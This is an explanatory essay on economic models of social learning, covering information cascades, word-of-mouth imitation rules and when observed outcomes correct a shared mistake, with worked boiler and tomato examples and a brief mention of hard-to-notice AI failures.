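# Learning from observed outcomes when harms are rare, delayed or hidden

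## What changes when people can see results as well as choices?

In economics, social learning means forming beliefs by seeing what other people choose, seeing the results, or talking to them. This is usually sensible, since other people often know things that the learner does not. But in one well-known failure, a whole population can settle on the worse of two options even though every member reasons correctly, because people keep treating each other's choices as evidence long after those choices have stopped providing any. Economists began to model this in the early 1990s, and *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews the three decades of work that followed.

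In the founding models, people see only each other's choices. In ordinary life they usually see some results too, such as a neighbour's new car breaking down or a cousin's operation going well. Outcome observation (economists also say payoff observation) means seeing or hearing both what an earlier person chose and how it turned out. This can correct a shared mistake, but it doesn't always.

### How a crowd stops using what it knows

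*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the standard illustration. A hundred people choose in turn between two restaurants, A and B. They all start out believing that A has a 51 percent chance of being better. Each person also has a private signal, a piece of evidence that the others do not see, and all the signals are equally reliable. Ninety-nine signals point to B, but the one person whose signal points to A chooses first and goes to A. The second person can infer the first person's signal from that choice. It cancels her own, so the slight initial preference for A decides the matter and she goes to A too. She would have gone there whatever her signal, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. All hundred eat at A, although their combined evidence makes it practically certain that B is better.

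*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) presents a version that is easier to calculate with. A new product is either good or bad, and at the start both are equally likely. People decide one after another whether to adopt it, and each sees all the earlier decisions. They adopt if they think the product is more likely to be good than bad, and toss a coin if they think the two equally likely.

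Suppose the product is a new model of boiler, and each household on a street has asked a different plumber about it. The plumbers are right two times out of three (an invented figure). A likelihood ratio is an observation's probability under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. We multiply the prior odds by this ratio to update them. A plumber's recommendation is twice as probable if the boiler is good as if it is bad, so it doubles the odds that the boiler is good, and a warning halves them.

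- Ann goes first. The odds start at 1 to 1, her plumber recommends the boiler, the odds rise to 2 to 1, and she buys.
- Bob sees the purchase and infers the recommendation. If his own plumber also recommends the boiler, his odds are 4 to 1 and he buys. If his plumber warns him off, his odds fall back to 1 to 1 and he tosses a coin. Say that he buys.
- Carol has to allow for that coin. Bob buys with probability 5/6 if the boiler is good and 2/3 if it is bad, so his purchase multiplies the odds by only 1.25. They now stand at 2.5 to 1. If Carol's plumber warns her, she halves them to 1.25 to 1, which still favours buying. She buys whatever her plumber told her.

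Carol is the first person to rationally ignore her own evidence. She would have bought whether the boiler was good or bad, so her purchase has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 for Dan, who comes fourth. The odds stay at 2.5 to 1 for Dan and every household after him, and each of them buys regardless of what the plumber said.

Economists call this situation an informational cascade, in which people act on what they learn from others regardless of their own private information. The visible result is a herd, where everyone makes the same choice, right or wrong. Fashion, social pressure and shared standards also produce uniform behaviour, but a cascade can happen without them. Nobody on the street is trying to conform, and no one gains from owning the same boiler as the neighbours.

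When people see only each other's choices, much of their private information is lost. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed in 1992 that if each signal is right with probability p, the crowd ends in the correct cascade with probability p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)]. For the plumbers, that is 5/7, or about 71 percent, compared with 67 percent for a household that relied only on its own plumber. Watching the neighbours therefore adds about five percentage points, however long the street. If the households had told each other what the plumbers said, the later ones would have been close to certain. Cascades also start early, and even when signals are barely better than a coin toss, the chance of getting through ten people without one is below 0.1 percent.

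Much of this depends on the assumption that Carol's plumber could only double or halve the odds. If some plumbers had evidence strong enough to overturn any public odds, one of them would eventually contradict the neighbours' shared view, and the neighbours would notice. *Herding with Multiple States* (Chen, 2026) restates the general result that, with two possible states and a finite list of actions, people reach the right choice in the long run if private signals can be arbitrarily strong, but can herd on the wrong one if signal strength is limited. The two cases differ less in practice, because when near-conclusive signals exist but are rare, public knowledge can grow so slowly that a cascade is a good approximation, as *Thought and Behavior Contagion in Capital Markets* (Hirshleifer and Teoh, 2008) points out.

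### What one result does

In Banerjee's formal model, people find out which options work only after everybody has chosen. If they found out earlier, the whole street would hear how Ann's boiler got through its first winter before Dan decided.

Suppose that 20 percent of good models and 60 percent of bad ones break down in their first winter (these figures are also invented), and that Ann's broke down. A breakdown is three times as likely if the model is bad, so the odds that it is good fall from 2.5 to about 0.83. A recommendation from Dan's plumber would double those odds to 1.67 and he would buy, while a warning would halve them to 0.42 and he would not. Dan's choice now depends on his own evidence again, so his neighbours can learn from it and the cascade ends.

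Suppose the two models differ less, so that the good one breaks down in 20 percent of homes and the bad one in 22 percent. The same breakdown then has a likelihood ratio of 1.1. It lowers the odds to 2.27, a warning lowers them further to 1.14, and Dan still buys. The table shows these cases and a few others.

| How many times more probable the bad result is if the boiler is bad | Public odds that it is good, after the result | Dan's odds if his plumber recommends it | Dan's odds if his plumber warns him | What Dan does |
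|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no result seen) | 2.5 | 5 | 1.25 | buys in either case |
| 1.1 | 2.27 | 4.55 | 1.14 | buys in either case |
| 1.5 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 0.83 | follows his plumber |
| 3 | 0.83 | 1.67 | 0.42 | follows his plumber |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.13 | refuses in either case |

The threshold is 1.25, the weight of Bob's purchase, and a weaker result doesn't change behaviour. The row for 1.5 shows that a result can end a cascade of any length even though it is weaker than a single plumber's opinion. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved this in 1992 and called cascades fragile because the public evidence has to outweigh only the last informative choice before the cascade began, "even if millions subsequently imitated".

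How fragile the herd is depends on the rule for ties. If undecided people follow their own signal, as Banerjee assumes in his formal model, two purchases on the street reveal two recommendations. The odds are then 4 to 1, and a result needs a likelihood ratio of at least 2 to change anyone's behaviour. Under either rule, a single result below the threshold changes nothing that an onlooker could see.

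Seeing results does make a difference, though, because even weak results accumulate. A purchase made inside a cascade multiplies the odds by exactly 1, so a million of them leave the odds unchanged. But three independent breakdowns that each multiply the odds by 1.1 together multiply them by 1.33, which exceeds the 1.25 threshold if no trouble-free winters have offset them. This is the main reason to expect that seeing outcomes can break a cascade, and Hirshleifer and Teoh list the payoffs of past choices among the kinds of news that can do so.

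In the 1992 paper's model, when signals are right 75 percent of the time and there is no public information, a crowd of 1,000 ends in the correct cascade with probability 0.81. The probability rises to 0.86 if, on average, one extra signal of the same quality becomes public during the sequence of decisions, and to 0.98 if ten do. The crowd eventually settles on the right choice if such news keeps arriving independently, with a fixed minimum chance of arriving before each decision.

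That proof covers news that arrives whatever people do, but the results of choices arrive less dependably. A good boiler also breaks down in one home out of five, so the same bad winter can end a correct cascade. If Dan's plumber then warns him and he refuses, the odds drop to 0.42 and the next household refuses even with a recommendation. People on the street stop buying a good boiler, so there are no new buyers' results to hear about. Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude in their 2021 survey that payoff information may break a wrong cascade but does not guarantee that people eventually learn the right choice. According to Chen, Danenberg and Wolitzky (2026) find that when people see their predecessors' payoffs instead of their actions, whether they learn can depend on their initial beliefs. In the standard two-state model, where people see actions and there are finitely many of them, it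 does not depend on those beliefs as long as people start by giving both states some chance.

Noisy public information that comes out before anyone has chosen can leave some people worse off, because those who choose later learn less from the early choices. Once a cascade is under way, people learn nothing from each other's choices, so any public evidence helps.

The 1992 paper takes a possible real case from Apodaca's study of a village in New Mexico. Growers there took up a hybrid seed corn that yielded three times as much as the old seed, and the share using it rose from zero in 1945 to 60 percent in 1947. Two years later it had fallen to 3 percent, because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse. The case shows how quickly a common practice can collapse when its results are frequent, prompt and easy to trace. The villagers could taste the corn at practically every meal, within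 a year of planting it, and they knew which crop it came from. The case does not show that the first growers were in a cascade, since a threefold yield is reason enough to plant something.

### Rare, delayed and latent harm

Take away any one of those properties and the correction gets harder.

A **rare harm** has a small probability per use, so most users never experience it. For example, almost every trip without a seat belt ends safely, so someone who learns from the neighbours' trips will hear mostly that nothing happened. Suppose the bad option injures one user in 1,000 and the good option one in 10,000. An observed injury then has a likelihood ratio of 10, which, according to the last row of the table, is enough to make the whole street switch options at once. But a person who hears about one user of the bad option has a 99.9 percent chance of hearing that all went well, and that news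 makes the option look very slightly better, by a factor of about 1.0009.

**Delayed harm** appears only some time after the choice that caused it. A teenager whose friends smoke sees friends in good health, and would see the same thing for years whether cigarettes were deadly or harmless. The harm may be common and eventually obvious, but it takes years to show. Until then, the likelihood ratio of a healthy-looking smoker is close to 1, much like that of a purchase inside a cascade, and everyone who starts smoking does so without the evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues, who used smoking as an example in 1992, argued that the number of people who already smoke is no reason to stop investigating the effects of smoking, since those people's choices may rest on very little information.

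The third departure is **latent harm**, a harm or fault that exists, and may be frequent and immediate, but that observers cannot yet see or trace to its cause. In the boiler example, the bad model's fault might be a slow leak of carbon monoxide, which has no smell and causes headaches that feel like the start of a cold. If 20 percent of homes with the good model report headaches over the winter and 22 percent of homes with the bad one do, then one neighbour's headache has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, which is too weak to stop Dan buying the boiler. A carbon monoxide alarm on Ann's wall would turn the same leak into strong evidence.

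The categories overlap. A single harm can be rare, slow and hard to trace, and someone with the right instrument may be able to detect a harm that is hidden from the user. The categories are worth distinguishing because their remedies differ. Hearing from more users raises the chance of catching a rare harm, but it does not shorten a delay that all users share.

Whether results correct a shared mistake therefore depends on which results people see, how soon they see them, how informative each result is, and how people respond. Ellison and Fudenberg modelled people who follow rules of thumb, and Banerjee and Fudenberg (2004) modelled generations of newcomers who each consult a sample of N earlier users before choosing. AI failures are a hard test for any such account because some are much easier to notice than others. When a chatbot gets a sum wrong, the user can see the error immediately,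 but a security hole it writes into a program may go unnoticed until an intruder finds it. Under what conditions do observed outcomes correct a shared mistake, and do AI failures meet them?

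## Can people who follow simple rules learn from one another's results?

Dan, deciding about his boiler, had to work out what each earlier purchase revealed about a plumber he had never met. Few people reason like that. In *Word-of-Mouth Communication and Social Learning*, Ellison and Fudenberg (1995) modelled people who simply ask a few others how things went and pick whatever did best. This rule sometimes leads everyone to the better option and sometimes to the worse one, depending on how many people each person asks. Asking more people often makes the outcome worse.

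### Asking around

As an invented example of Ellison and Fudenberg's two options, suppose every gardener in a large town grows either red or yellow tomatoes. Two kinds of luck affect a harvest. A common shock affects all users of an option, as when a wet summer suits the yellow variety. An individual shock affects one user, such as a gardener with slugs.

In a "red summer" the average red harvest is larger than the average yellow one by θ, and in a "yellow summer" it is smaller by θ. Each summer is red with probability p, regardless of the previous summer, so red is the better variety if p is above one half. Individual shocks follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The ratio θ/σ measures how large a summer's true difference is relative to the luck of a single garden.

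Each autumn a share α of the gardeners reconsiders which variety to plant, and the others stay with the one they have. A gardener who reconsiders asks N others, picked at random, about their harvests that summer. She averages the harvests for each variety, including her own, and plants the variety with the higher average.

The gardener can switch only to a variety that somebody in her sample has grown, which Ellison and Fudenberg call the must-see condition. If she and everyone she asks grew yellow, she plants yellow again, however bad the summer was, because she has no results from red to compare. She also considers only the latest season, so after one bad year with red she ignores the ten good years before it. And she compares averages without considering how many gardens each one includes, so a single lucky yellow harvest can outweigh nine decent red ones.

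### One neighbour each

The model is easiest to follow when N is 1 and each gardener compares her harvest with one other gardener's. Let x be the share of gardeners growing red, and q the chance that a red grower's harvest this summer beats a yellow grower's. Only conversations between a red grower and a yellow grower can change x.

- A share αx(1−x) of the town grows yellow, reconsiders, and happens to ask a red grower. A fraction q of these people switch to red.
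- An equal share grows red, reconsiders, and happens to ask a yellow grower. A fraction 1−q of them switch to yellow.

Subtracting the losses from the gains gives next year's share:

x' = x + αx(1−x)q − αx(1−x)(1−q) = x + αx(1−x)(2q−1)

The factor x(1−x) is largest when the town is evenly split and shrinks towards zero as either variety becomes rare. The must-see condition causes this, since growers of a rare variety seldom appear in anyone's sample.

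Suppose that p = 0.6 and θ/σ = 2, so that red does better in six summers out of ten and the difference is fairly easy to see. (The calculations from here to the end of the section are worked examples, not figures from the papers.) The gap between two individual harvests has a standard deviation of σ√2, so q is about 0.92 in a red summer and 0.08 in a yellow one, and 2q−1 is about +0.84 or −0.84.

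Three yellow summers in a row reduce red's share from 50 percent to 44 percent if a tenth of the gardeners reconsider each year, and to 8 percent if eight in ten do. The chance of such a run in any given three years is 6.4 percent, so a town will have one before long.

### Why the logarithm decides

Whether red can recover from 8 percent depends on how a small share grows. When x is close to zero, 1−x is close to 1, and the equation is approximately x' = x[1 + α(2q−1)]. So each summer multiplies red's share by one of two numbers.

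With α = 0.1, when red is the rare variety, a red summer multiplies its share by 1.084 and a yellow summer multiplies it by 0.916. Ten typical summers, six red and four yellow, multiply the share by 1.084⁶ × 0.916⁴, or about 1.14, so red slowly recovers and can't die out. If yellow is the rare variety, it has four good summers and six bad ones, so its share falls by about 18 percent and it eventually dies out.

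With α = 0.8, when red is rare, its share is multiplied by 1.674 after a summer in which red does better and by 0.326 after one in which yellow does better. Red still does better in six summers out of ten, but over ten typical summers its share falls to about 25 percent of its starting value. A yellow summer removes about two thirds of the red growers, and the remaining third would have to triple to make up the loss, but a red summer adds only 67 percent. When yellow is rare, its share falls even further, to about 1 percent of its starting value over ten typical summers. Whichever variety becomes rare first therefore tends to disappear, so the town can end up stuck with yellow even though red is better and everyone reports their harvests honestly.

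The simple average is misleading here. It is 0.6 × 1.674 + 0.4 × 0.326, or about 1.13, which suggests that a rare red gains 13 percent a year. But the share in any one town comes from multiplying the yearly factors together, and the average is high only because of a few towns with long runs of red summers. In a typical town the share shrinks. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so that the law of large numbers applies to the sum. The long-run growth rate of a rare option is the average of the logarithm of its yearly factor, which for red is

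p × log[1 + α(2q−1)] in red summers, plus (1−p) × log[1 − α(2q−1)] in yellow ones, with q = 0.92 in both terms.

If this drift is positive, the option recovers whenever it becomes rare, but if it is negative, the option can die out. For the tomatoes, red's drift changes sign when α is about 0.46.

A low α helps because the town's shares then depend on many past summers, even though the gardeners don't remember them. When only a tenth of the gardeners reconsider each year, the better variety's small advantage has time to show. When nearly everyone reconsiders, the shares depend mostly on last summer's weather.

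### Asking more people

Suppose that each gardener asks N others and that red is rare, so hardly anyone hears about two red gardens at once. For every time a red grower reconsiders, her harvest is compared N+1 times on average, once by her and N times by others who ask her. Each comparison is between one red harvest and the average of N yellow ones. If red wins with probability q_N, its share is multiplied by 1 − α + α(N+1)q_N. With N = 1, this is the same factor as before.

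The table gives the typical yearly growth of each variety while it is rare, with α = 0.8 and the other numbers unchanged.

| People asked (N) | Red (better), when rare | Yellow (worse), when rare | What happens in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −13% | −37% | everyone grows the same variety, possibly yellow |
| 2 | +10% | −27% | everyone grows red |
| 3 | +31% | −17% | everyone grows red |
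| 4 | +52% | −7% | everyone grows red |
| 5 | +72% | +2% | both varieties persist |
| 10 | +167% | +47% | both varieties persist |

The table shows three long-run outcomes. In the first, which economists call inefficient herding, either option loses users when it is rare, so everyone ends up choosing the same option, which may be the worse one. Efficient learning occurs when only the better option can recover from being rare. If both can recover, the result is lasting diversity, in which both options stay in use and their shares keep rising and falling.

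Asking more people makes a rare option easier to find, which is why red recovers between the first row and the second. It also makes yellow easier to find, and from the fifth row on yellow never disappears. A few gardeners always use yellow by chance, and after each yellow summer many others hear about their success and copy them.

A larger sample shows a gardener more accurately which variety did better last summer, but not which is better over many summers. Averaging over many gardens removes the effect of slugs but not of the weather, because every garden in the sample had the same summer. With very large samples, everyone who reconsiders knows which variety did better last summer and plants it. Red does better in 60 percent of summers, so its share averages 60 percent over the years, and on average two gardeners in five are growing the worse variety. A gardener who asks only two or three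 people will often hear nothing about a rare variety, so she is less likely to abandon the common one after a single bad summer. This helps her if the common variety became common by doing well.

Ellison and Fudenberg conclude that efficient outcomes tend to occur when each person samples only a few others, though how few depends on the model's other parameters. With α = 0.1, the whole town ends up using red if each person asks one other, but yellow remains in use if each person asks two.

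They also find that less communication makes unanimity more likely, even when p is exactly one half and neither variety is better. In that case, with N = 1, the drift is negative for both varieties at every value of α, because a gain of some percentage followed by a loss of the same percentage always leaves less than there was at the start. The town ends up growing a single variety only because of the order of the summers. Finding red tomatoes in every garden would then be no evidence that red is better, though an outsider who knew that the gardeners compared harvests every year might take it as strong evidence.

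### Popularity as a substitute for memory

Gardeners who can't remember past summers can still see what most people grow, which partly reflects how those summers went. Ellison and Fudenberg explored this idea in an earlier paper, *Rules of Thumb for Social Learning* (1993), in which people again ignore historical data but may lean towards the more popular technology.

Suppose the local newspaper prints the average harvest of each variety every autumn, so that individual luck averages out and the must-see condition no longer matters. A gardener who reconsiders plants red if its average harvest last summer exceeded yellow's by at least m(1−2x), where x is the share of gardeners growing red and m is the weight she puts on popularity. If the varieties are equally common, red only has to match yellow. If nearly everyone grows yellow, red has to exceed it by almost m, whereas if nearly everyone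 grows red, she will plant red even if it fell short by almost m.

Suppose red yields 1 kilo more per plant on average, and the weather shifts that lead by anywhere from −3 to +3 kilos, with all values equally likely. Red's lead in a given summer would then be between −2 and +4 kilos.

- With m = 0, people follow last summer's winner. Red wins two summers in three, so its share averages two thirds and never settles.
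- With m = 3, a town that grows almost only red will stay with it, since red would have to lose by nearly 3 kilos and never loses by more than 2. A town that grows almost only yellow can still change, because red wins by 3 kilos or more in one summer out of six. Red eventually takes over for good.
- With m = 5, red can't break into a town that grows almost only yellow, because it would have to win by nearly 5 kilos and never wins by more than 4. The town is stuck with whichever variety was popular early on.

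Giving popularity a moderate weight therefore works better than ignoring it or deferring to it. In this example any weight m between 2 and 4 works, and m = 3, the size of the largest weather shift, would work however small red's true advantage was. At that weight, the chance that red does well enough to be chosen is always higher than its current share, so on average its share grows until everyone has chosen it. But gardeners need to know how variable the weather is to choose the right weight, and the model gives them no way to learn this.

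The drawback is that people can be slow to adopt a better technology. When m = 3, a newcomer gains users in only about one summer out of six, even though it is better from its first day. *Rules of Thumb for Social Learning* reports this as a general weakness of simple rules, which sometimes serve people fairly well in the end, but under which a better technology that has only just arrived may take a long time to catch on.

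The 1993 paper also considers a setting in which each technology suits some people better than others. In a valley of gardens, for example, red might do best at the warm lower end and yellow at the cool upper end. A gardener who asks only her nearest neighbours hears from people with conditions like her own, which helps her choose well, but a good variety can then spread up the valley only a few gardens at a time. If she asks people farther away, news of a good variety travels faster, but what she hears is less relevant to her own garden.

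### Better, or better by how much?

The gardeners also ignore the size of the difference. With N = 1, a harvest that is larger by a gram affects their choice as much as one that is larger by five kilos. Schlag (1996), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, calls this rule "imitate if better" and cites Ellison and Fudenberg among those who use it. In his model, people also see one other person's result and forget everything earlier. He looked for rules that never lower a person's expected payoff (the average value of the result), whatever the odds attached to the options, and found that "imitate if better" can lower it.

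When people follow the rule "imitate if better", they copy anyone whose result beat their own, and this can spread the worse option. For example, suppose a steady option always pays 5, while a risky one pays 6 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 4.8. When a steady user meets a risky user, the steady user switches with probability 0.8 and the risky user with probability 0.2. The risky option therefore spreads, even though it pays less on average.

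Schlag shows that the best rule is to copy a person who did better with a probability proportional to how much better that person did. With payoffs between 0 and 6, the probability can be the gap divided by 6. The steady user then switches with probability 0.8 × 1/6, or 0.13, and the risky user with probability 0.2 × 5/6, or 0.17, so on average people now move towards the better option. If everyone in a large population follows this rule and asks others at random, most people will very probably end up using the best of the options present at the start.

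A variant of the rule works without anyone seeing another person's result. An earlier version of *Why Imitate, and if so, How?* (Schlag, 1994) describes people who become dissatisfied in proportion to how far their own payoff falls short of the maximum, and who then copy whomever they happen to meet. In the example, steady users switch with probability 1/6 and risky users with an average probability of 1/5. The difference is 1/30, the same as under the other rule, so people who react to their own disappointments in the right proportion can learn as quickly as people who compare results.

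Both rules need a limit on how good or bad a payoff can be, because a probability can't exceed 1. The wider the range of possible payoffs, the more weakly people must respond to ordinary differences, so allowing for disasters makes them very slow to learn about anything else. If the worst possible payoff were −1,000 instead of 0, a steady user who saw a result one point better could copy it with a probability of at most 1 in 1,006.

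Schlag also assumes that one person's luck is independent of another's, which excludes shared influences such as weather. His test uses the expected change in payoff, but an option can gain on average and still die out in a typical town, as in the red tomato example. Proportional copying takes the size of payoffs into account, but it does not by itself protect a population from a shared run of bad summers.

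### What the gardeners never meet

In the 1995 model, people ask growers about their crop only after the harvest. If red tomatoes damaged the soil after ten years, a woman who grew them would still truthfully report an excellent crop in the first autumn, and her neighbours would be right to believe that red had done better so far.

Growers also answer accurately whenever someone asks, so nobody hides a ruined crop or blames the weather for a fault in the seed. A gardener asks a random sample of people in the town, so on average she hears about each variety in proportion to its share, and about failures as readily as successes.

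The bell curve matters most for rare harms. Under a normal distribution, a harvest five standard deviations below the average for that variety and summer occurs about once in 3.5 million gardens, and results are as likely to be unusually good as unusually bad. In this model, the variety that usually wins therefore also has the higher average. Counting wins is then a reasonable way to find the better option, which makes the gardeners' rule more sensible here than it would be elsewhere. But an option that did slightly better 999 times in 1,000 and killed its user the other time would have a q close to 1, and it would spread through the town almost as fast as one that was really better.

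Unlike the gardeners, fully rational listeners could account for the weather and for how many gardens each average covers. But they too would need the harm to show up in the reports they hear.

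## Do fully rational listeners end up with the better choice?

The gardeners went wrong partly because they forgot earlier summers and ignored how popular each variety was. Banerjee and Fudenberg (2004), in *Word-of-mouth learning*, model people who make neither mistake. Each person still hears from only a few earlier users, but draws every conclusion the evidence supports. Under some conditions, the whole population ends up with the better option, even if nobody talks to more than two others.

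### A town of newcomers

Boilers fit this model better than tomatoes because each person chooses only once. Suppose every household in a town has boiler A or boiler B, and one is better for everybody. Each year a fraction γ of households move away and newcomers replace them. Before buying a boiler, each newcomer asks N existing households which one they have and how satisfied they are. Luck varies from home to home, so one satisfied owner doesn't prove that a boiler is better, but no shared factor like the weather affects all of a boiler's owners at once.

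In the main version of the model, newcomers hear about each boiler in proportion to its share of the town, which economists call proportional sampling. They can't see the shares, but they know how the process works, so they can calculate how common A would be by now if it were better and if it were worse. Hearing that someone owns an A is therefore evidence about A, in addition to whatever the owner reports.

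The worked examples in this section are not from the paper. As before, the better boiler breaks down in 20 percent of homes in a winter and the worse one in 60 percent. Newcomers start out thinking A and B are equally likely to be the better boiler, and they toss a coin if they are still undecided after asking around. They also know that 60 percent of the town has the better boiler, but not which one that is.

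### Why the average can't fall

A newcomer could buy whatever boiler the first household he talks to has, and ignore everything else he hears. He would then have a 60 percent chance of getting the better boiler, the same as a household picked at random. Rational newcomers must do at least this well, so the town's average satisfaction can never fall. It rises if they can improve on copying by using anything else they hear. It can't rise without limit, because nobody can do better than someone who knows which boiler is better. The town must therefore approach a state in which copying the first household is as good as any other rule. Most of Banerjee and Fudenberg's results come from working out what those states look like.

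Wolitzky (2018), in *Learning from Others’ Outcomes*, calls this argument the improvement principle and notes that it only works if people see choices as well as results. A farmer may see that a neighbour's maize failed without knowing how much fertiliser the neighbour used, so he can't copy the neighbour's choice. In Wolitzky's example, one crop in ten fails with a full teaspoon of fertiliser per plant. With half a teaspoon, the failure rate is either 20 percent, which the saving on fertiliser would justify, or 30 percent, which it would not. If all farmers chose correctly, failed crops would be more common when half a teaspoon was the right amount. But Wolitzky shows that when the first farmers are not well informed, later ones always read a failed crop as evidence against using less. Some of them keep choosing wrongly, however many harvests each one sees. Danenberg and Wolitzky (2026),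 in *Sequential Social Learning from Outcomes*, find that accurate private information can make this worse, because it makes other people's hidden choices harder to guess.

### One informant or two

When each newcomer has one informant (N = 1), the better boiler's share grows at first. Newcomers who hear of a working boiler buy the same model, and those who hear of a breakdown buy the other one. If 60 percent of the town has the better boiler, 72 percent of newcomers buy it.

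The share of households with the better boiler stops rising at 75 percent. At that share, meeting an owner of A is three times as likely if A is better than if it is worse, and a breakdown is three times as likely if A is worse. These cancel, so a newcomer who hears that an A broke down no longer has a reason to prefer B. If the share were any higher, he would buy A despite the breakdown. Every newcomer would then copy the household he asked, and new purchases would have the same shares as old ones. A quarter of the town permanently has the worse boiler, even though its owners report their breakdowns honestly and everyone reasons correctly.

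Banerjee and Fudenberg's Theorem 5 covers the case where N = 1, there are two possible states of the world (A is better, or B is), and a single report has limited strength. They prove that the population then always ends up in a region where people copy whatever they see, and that it reaches full efficiency only if it started there.

A second informant changes this because the two may own different boilers. In a town where 75 percent of households have the better boiler, 37.5 percent of newcomers hear about one of each. Such a sample gives no evidence about which boiler is more popular, so the newcomer decides on the reports alone. He chooses the better boiler 70 percent of the time, counting coin tosses when both boilers worked or both failed. Another 56.25 percent of newcomers hear only about the better boiler and buy it. Altogether 82.5 percent choose the better boiler, so its share starts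 to rise again and keeps rising as long as some newcomers hear about both.

Theorem 1 generalises this. If sampling is proportional, N is at least 2 and the reports carry any information, everyone ends up making the same choice, though not necessarily the right one. The proof is by contradiction. If copying the first person were the best rule, copying the second would be just as good, because the order in which a newcomer meets people is arbitrary. Anyone who had heard about one A and one B would then have to be indifferent between them, whatever their owners said. That can't be true if the reports contain information, so copying is never the best rule while both boilers remain in use.

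With three or more informants, the town converges on a single choice even if the reports contain no information, because a newcomer can learn from the majority. If 60 percent of households have the better boiler, the majority in a sample of three has it 64.8 percent of the time.

In the word-of-mouth model, chance gives some newcomers an evenly split sample, so they have to rely on their own evidence and their choices help reveal the truth. Nobody did this on Dan's street, where every household saw the same history. Banerjee and Fudenberg imagine a variation on that kind of street in which every fifth person has to choose without seeing what the others did. Everyone else can tell who these people are, and over time their choices reveal the truth. Mixed samples have a similar effect only if people's samples are independent. If everyone talked to the same two households, there might be no mixed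 samples.

Rational listeners also know when to disregard a lone dissenter. Suppose 1 percent of the town has the worse boiler and each newcomer asks five households. About 5 percent of newcomers hear from one owner of the worse boiler and four owners of the better one. If, like the gardeners, these newcomers went by the reports and ignored the four-to-one majority, and they chose wrongly 30 percent of the time, about 1.5 percent of all newcomers would buy the worse boiler, so its share would grow and it would never disappear. Newcomers who knew how close the town was to agreement would choose the better boiler, as the four owners did.

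### Whether the shared choice is right

Theorem 4 shows that the town converges to the better boiler from any starting point if the conditions of Theorem 1 and two further conditions hold.

- The starting shares depend only on which boiler is better, and everyone knows how. If 55 percent of the first households would buy A when it is better and 40 percent when it is worse, newcomers know both figures.
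- Whatever sample a newcomer draws, there is some possible set of reports that would overturn the initial preference for A. (Banerjee and Fudenberg assume that A looks at least slightly better at the start.)

To see why these conditions are enough, suppose that everyone would end up with A whether or not it was better. Newcomers would know this, so they could learn nothing from A's popularity. They would have to rely on their initial preference and the reports, some of which would be bad enough to make them buy B. More of them would buy B if A was worse, so from then on newcomers could again learn something from the shares.

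The condition that newcomers know the starting shares is hard to meet. A's maker may have offered an introductory discount to an unknown number of early buyers, or the early buyers may have had an unusual taste for novelty. A newcomer who finds A everywhere then can't be sure whether it spread because it was better. The town can then settle on the worse boiler, and two quantities limit how likely that is.

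The first is the decision threshold C, the odds in favour of A at which a newcomer is indifferent between the boilers. It equals the loss from buying A if it is worse, divided by the gain from buying it if it is better. If both are £300, C is 1. The second is the maximum informativeness r, the largest likelihood ratio that the reports in one newcomer's sample can have, in either direction. In the example, a breakdown has a likelihood ratio of 3, so with two informants r is 9.

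If everyone has A, the herd lasts only if newcomers buy A even after hearing the worst possible reports. Those reports divide the odds in favour of A by r, and the result must still be at least C. The odds before the reports must therefore be at least rC to 1, which means that the chance of A being the worse boiler is at most

1/(1 + rC).

If everyone has B, newcomers must reject A even after hearing the reports most favourable to it. These multiply the odds by r, and the result can't exceed C. The odds before the reports are then at most C/r, so the chance that the town has wrongly rejected A is at most

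C/(C + r).

With C = 1, both limits are 10 percent if r is 9 and 1 percent if r is 99. Banerjee and Fudenberg give only C/(C + r) as the limit on the chance of a wrong outcome, but the other expression, which follows from the same condition, is larger when C is below 1. If buying A would gain £600 when it is better and lose £300 when it is worse, C is 0.5. With r = 9, the limit is then about 5 percent for a wrong rejection and 18 percent for a wrong adoption. People who have more to gain than to lose will buy on weaker evidence, so they can more easily get stuck buying the worse option.

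Suppose that C = 1 and that there is a 60 percent chance that A is better and becomes popular, a 5 percent chance that A is worse but becomes popular because of a discount, and a 35 percent chance that A is worse and B becomes popular. A buyer who sees A everywhere then has odds of 12 to 1 that A is better. Two breakdown reports divide those odds by 9, to 1.33 to 1, so she still buys A. A town that has settled on A because of the discount therefore stays with it. With a third informant, three breakdown reports would divide the odds by 27, which is enough to change her mind, so the wrong herd could not last.

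A wrong herd of this kind is also easier to break up than a correct one. Banerjee and Fudenberg show that any small change that raises average satisfaction above its level in the herd starts the town moving away from it, because the average can't fall back. The town returns to the efficient outcome after a small disturbance.

The value of r depends on the strongest report that could arrive, however unlikely it is. In the rare-harm example from the first section, the bad option injures one user in 1,000 and the good one injures one in 10,000. Two injured informants have a combined likelihood ratio of 100, so the limit on a wrong herd is about 1 percent, much better than for the boilers. But if everyone uses the bad option, only one newcomer in a million will ask two injured people. The model assumes an infinite population, so every possible sample reaches someone in every period. In a town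 with 1,000 newcomers a year, such a sample would occur about once in 1,000 years.

### Unrepresentative samples

People don't always hear about options in proportion to how often those options are used. In this part of the model, listeners know exactly how their samples are biased and allow for it, but the bias can still cause harm because it changes what information reaches them.

People may talk about a rare option because it is unusual. Suppose that only 1 percent of households have the worse boiler, but it looks so odd that it comes up in 15 percent of conversations. With two informants, 2.25 percent of newcomers hear only about this boiler. If it were the better one, nearly everyone would have it, and such a sample would be about 32 times as probable. Two reported breakdowns can't outweigh that, since together they are only 9 times as probable if the boiler is the worse one. All these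 newcomers therefore buy it, and its share starts to rise above 1 percent. In Theorem 6, Banerjee and Fudenberg show that the efficient outcome is unstable whenever samples made up entirely of a rare option are more common than the option itself and each report provides only limited evidence.

The opposite bias, overlooking rare choices, helps a population stay with the right choice once nearly everyone has made it. It can also let A keep a majority whether or not A is better.

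If a magazine gave balanced coverage by matching every newcomer with one owner of each boiler, newcomers could learn nothing from popularity. Each generation would have to decide from two reports alone, and 30 percent of newcomers would choose wrongly each time. With proportional sampling and two informants, the error rate would fall towards zero. Very large samples solve the problem under any of these biases, since a newcomer who hears enough reports can ignore popularity and compare the boilers directly. The gardeners couldn't do this because all their reports came from the same summer.

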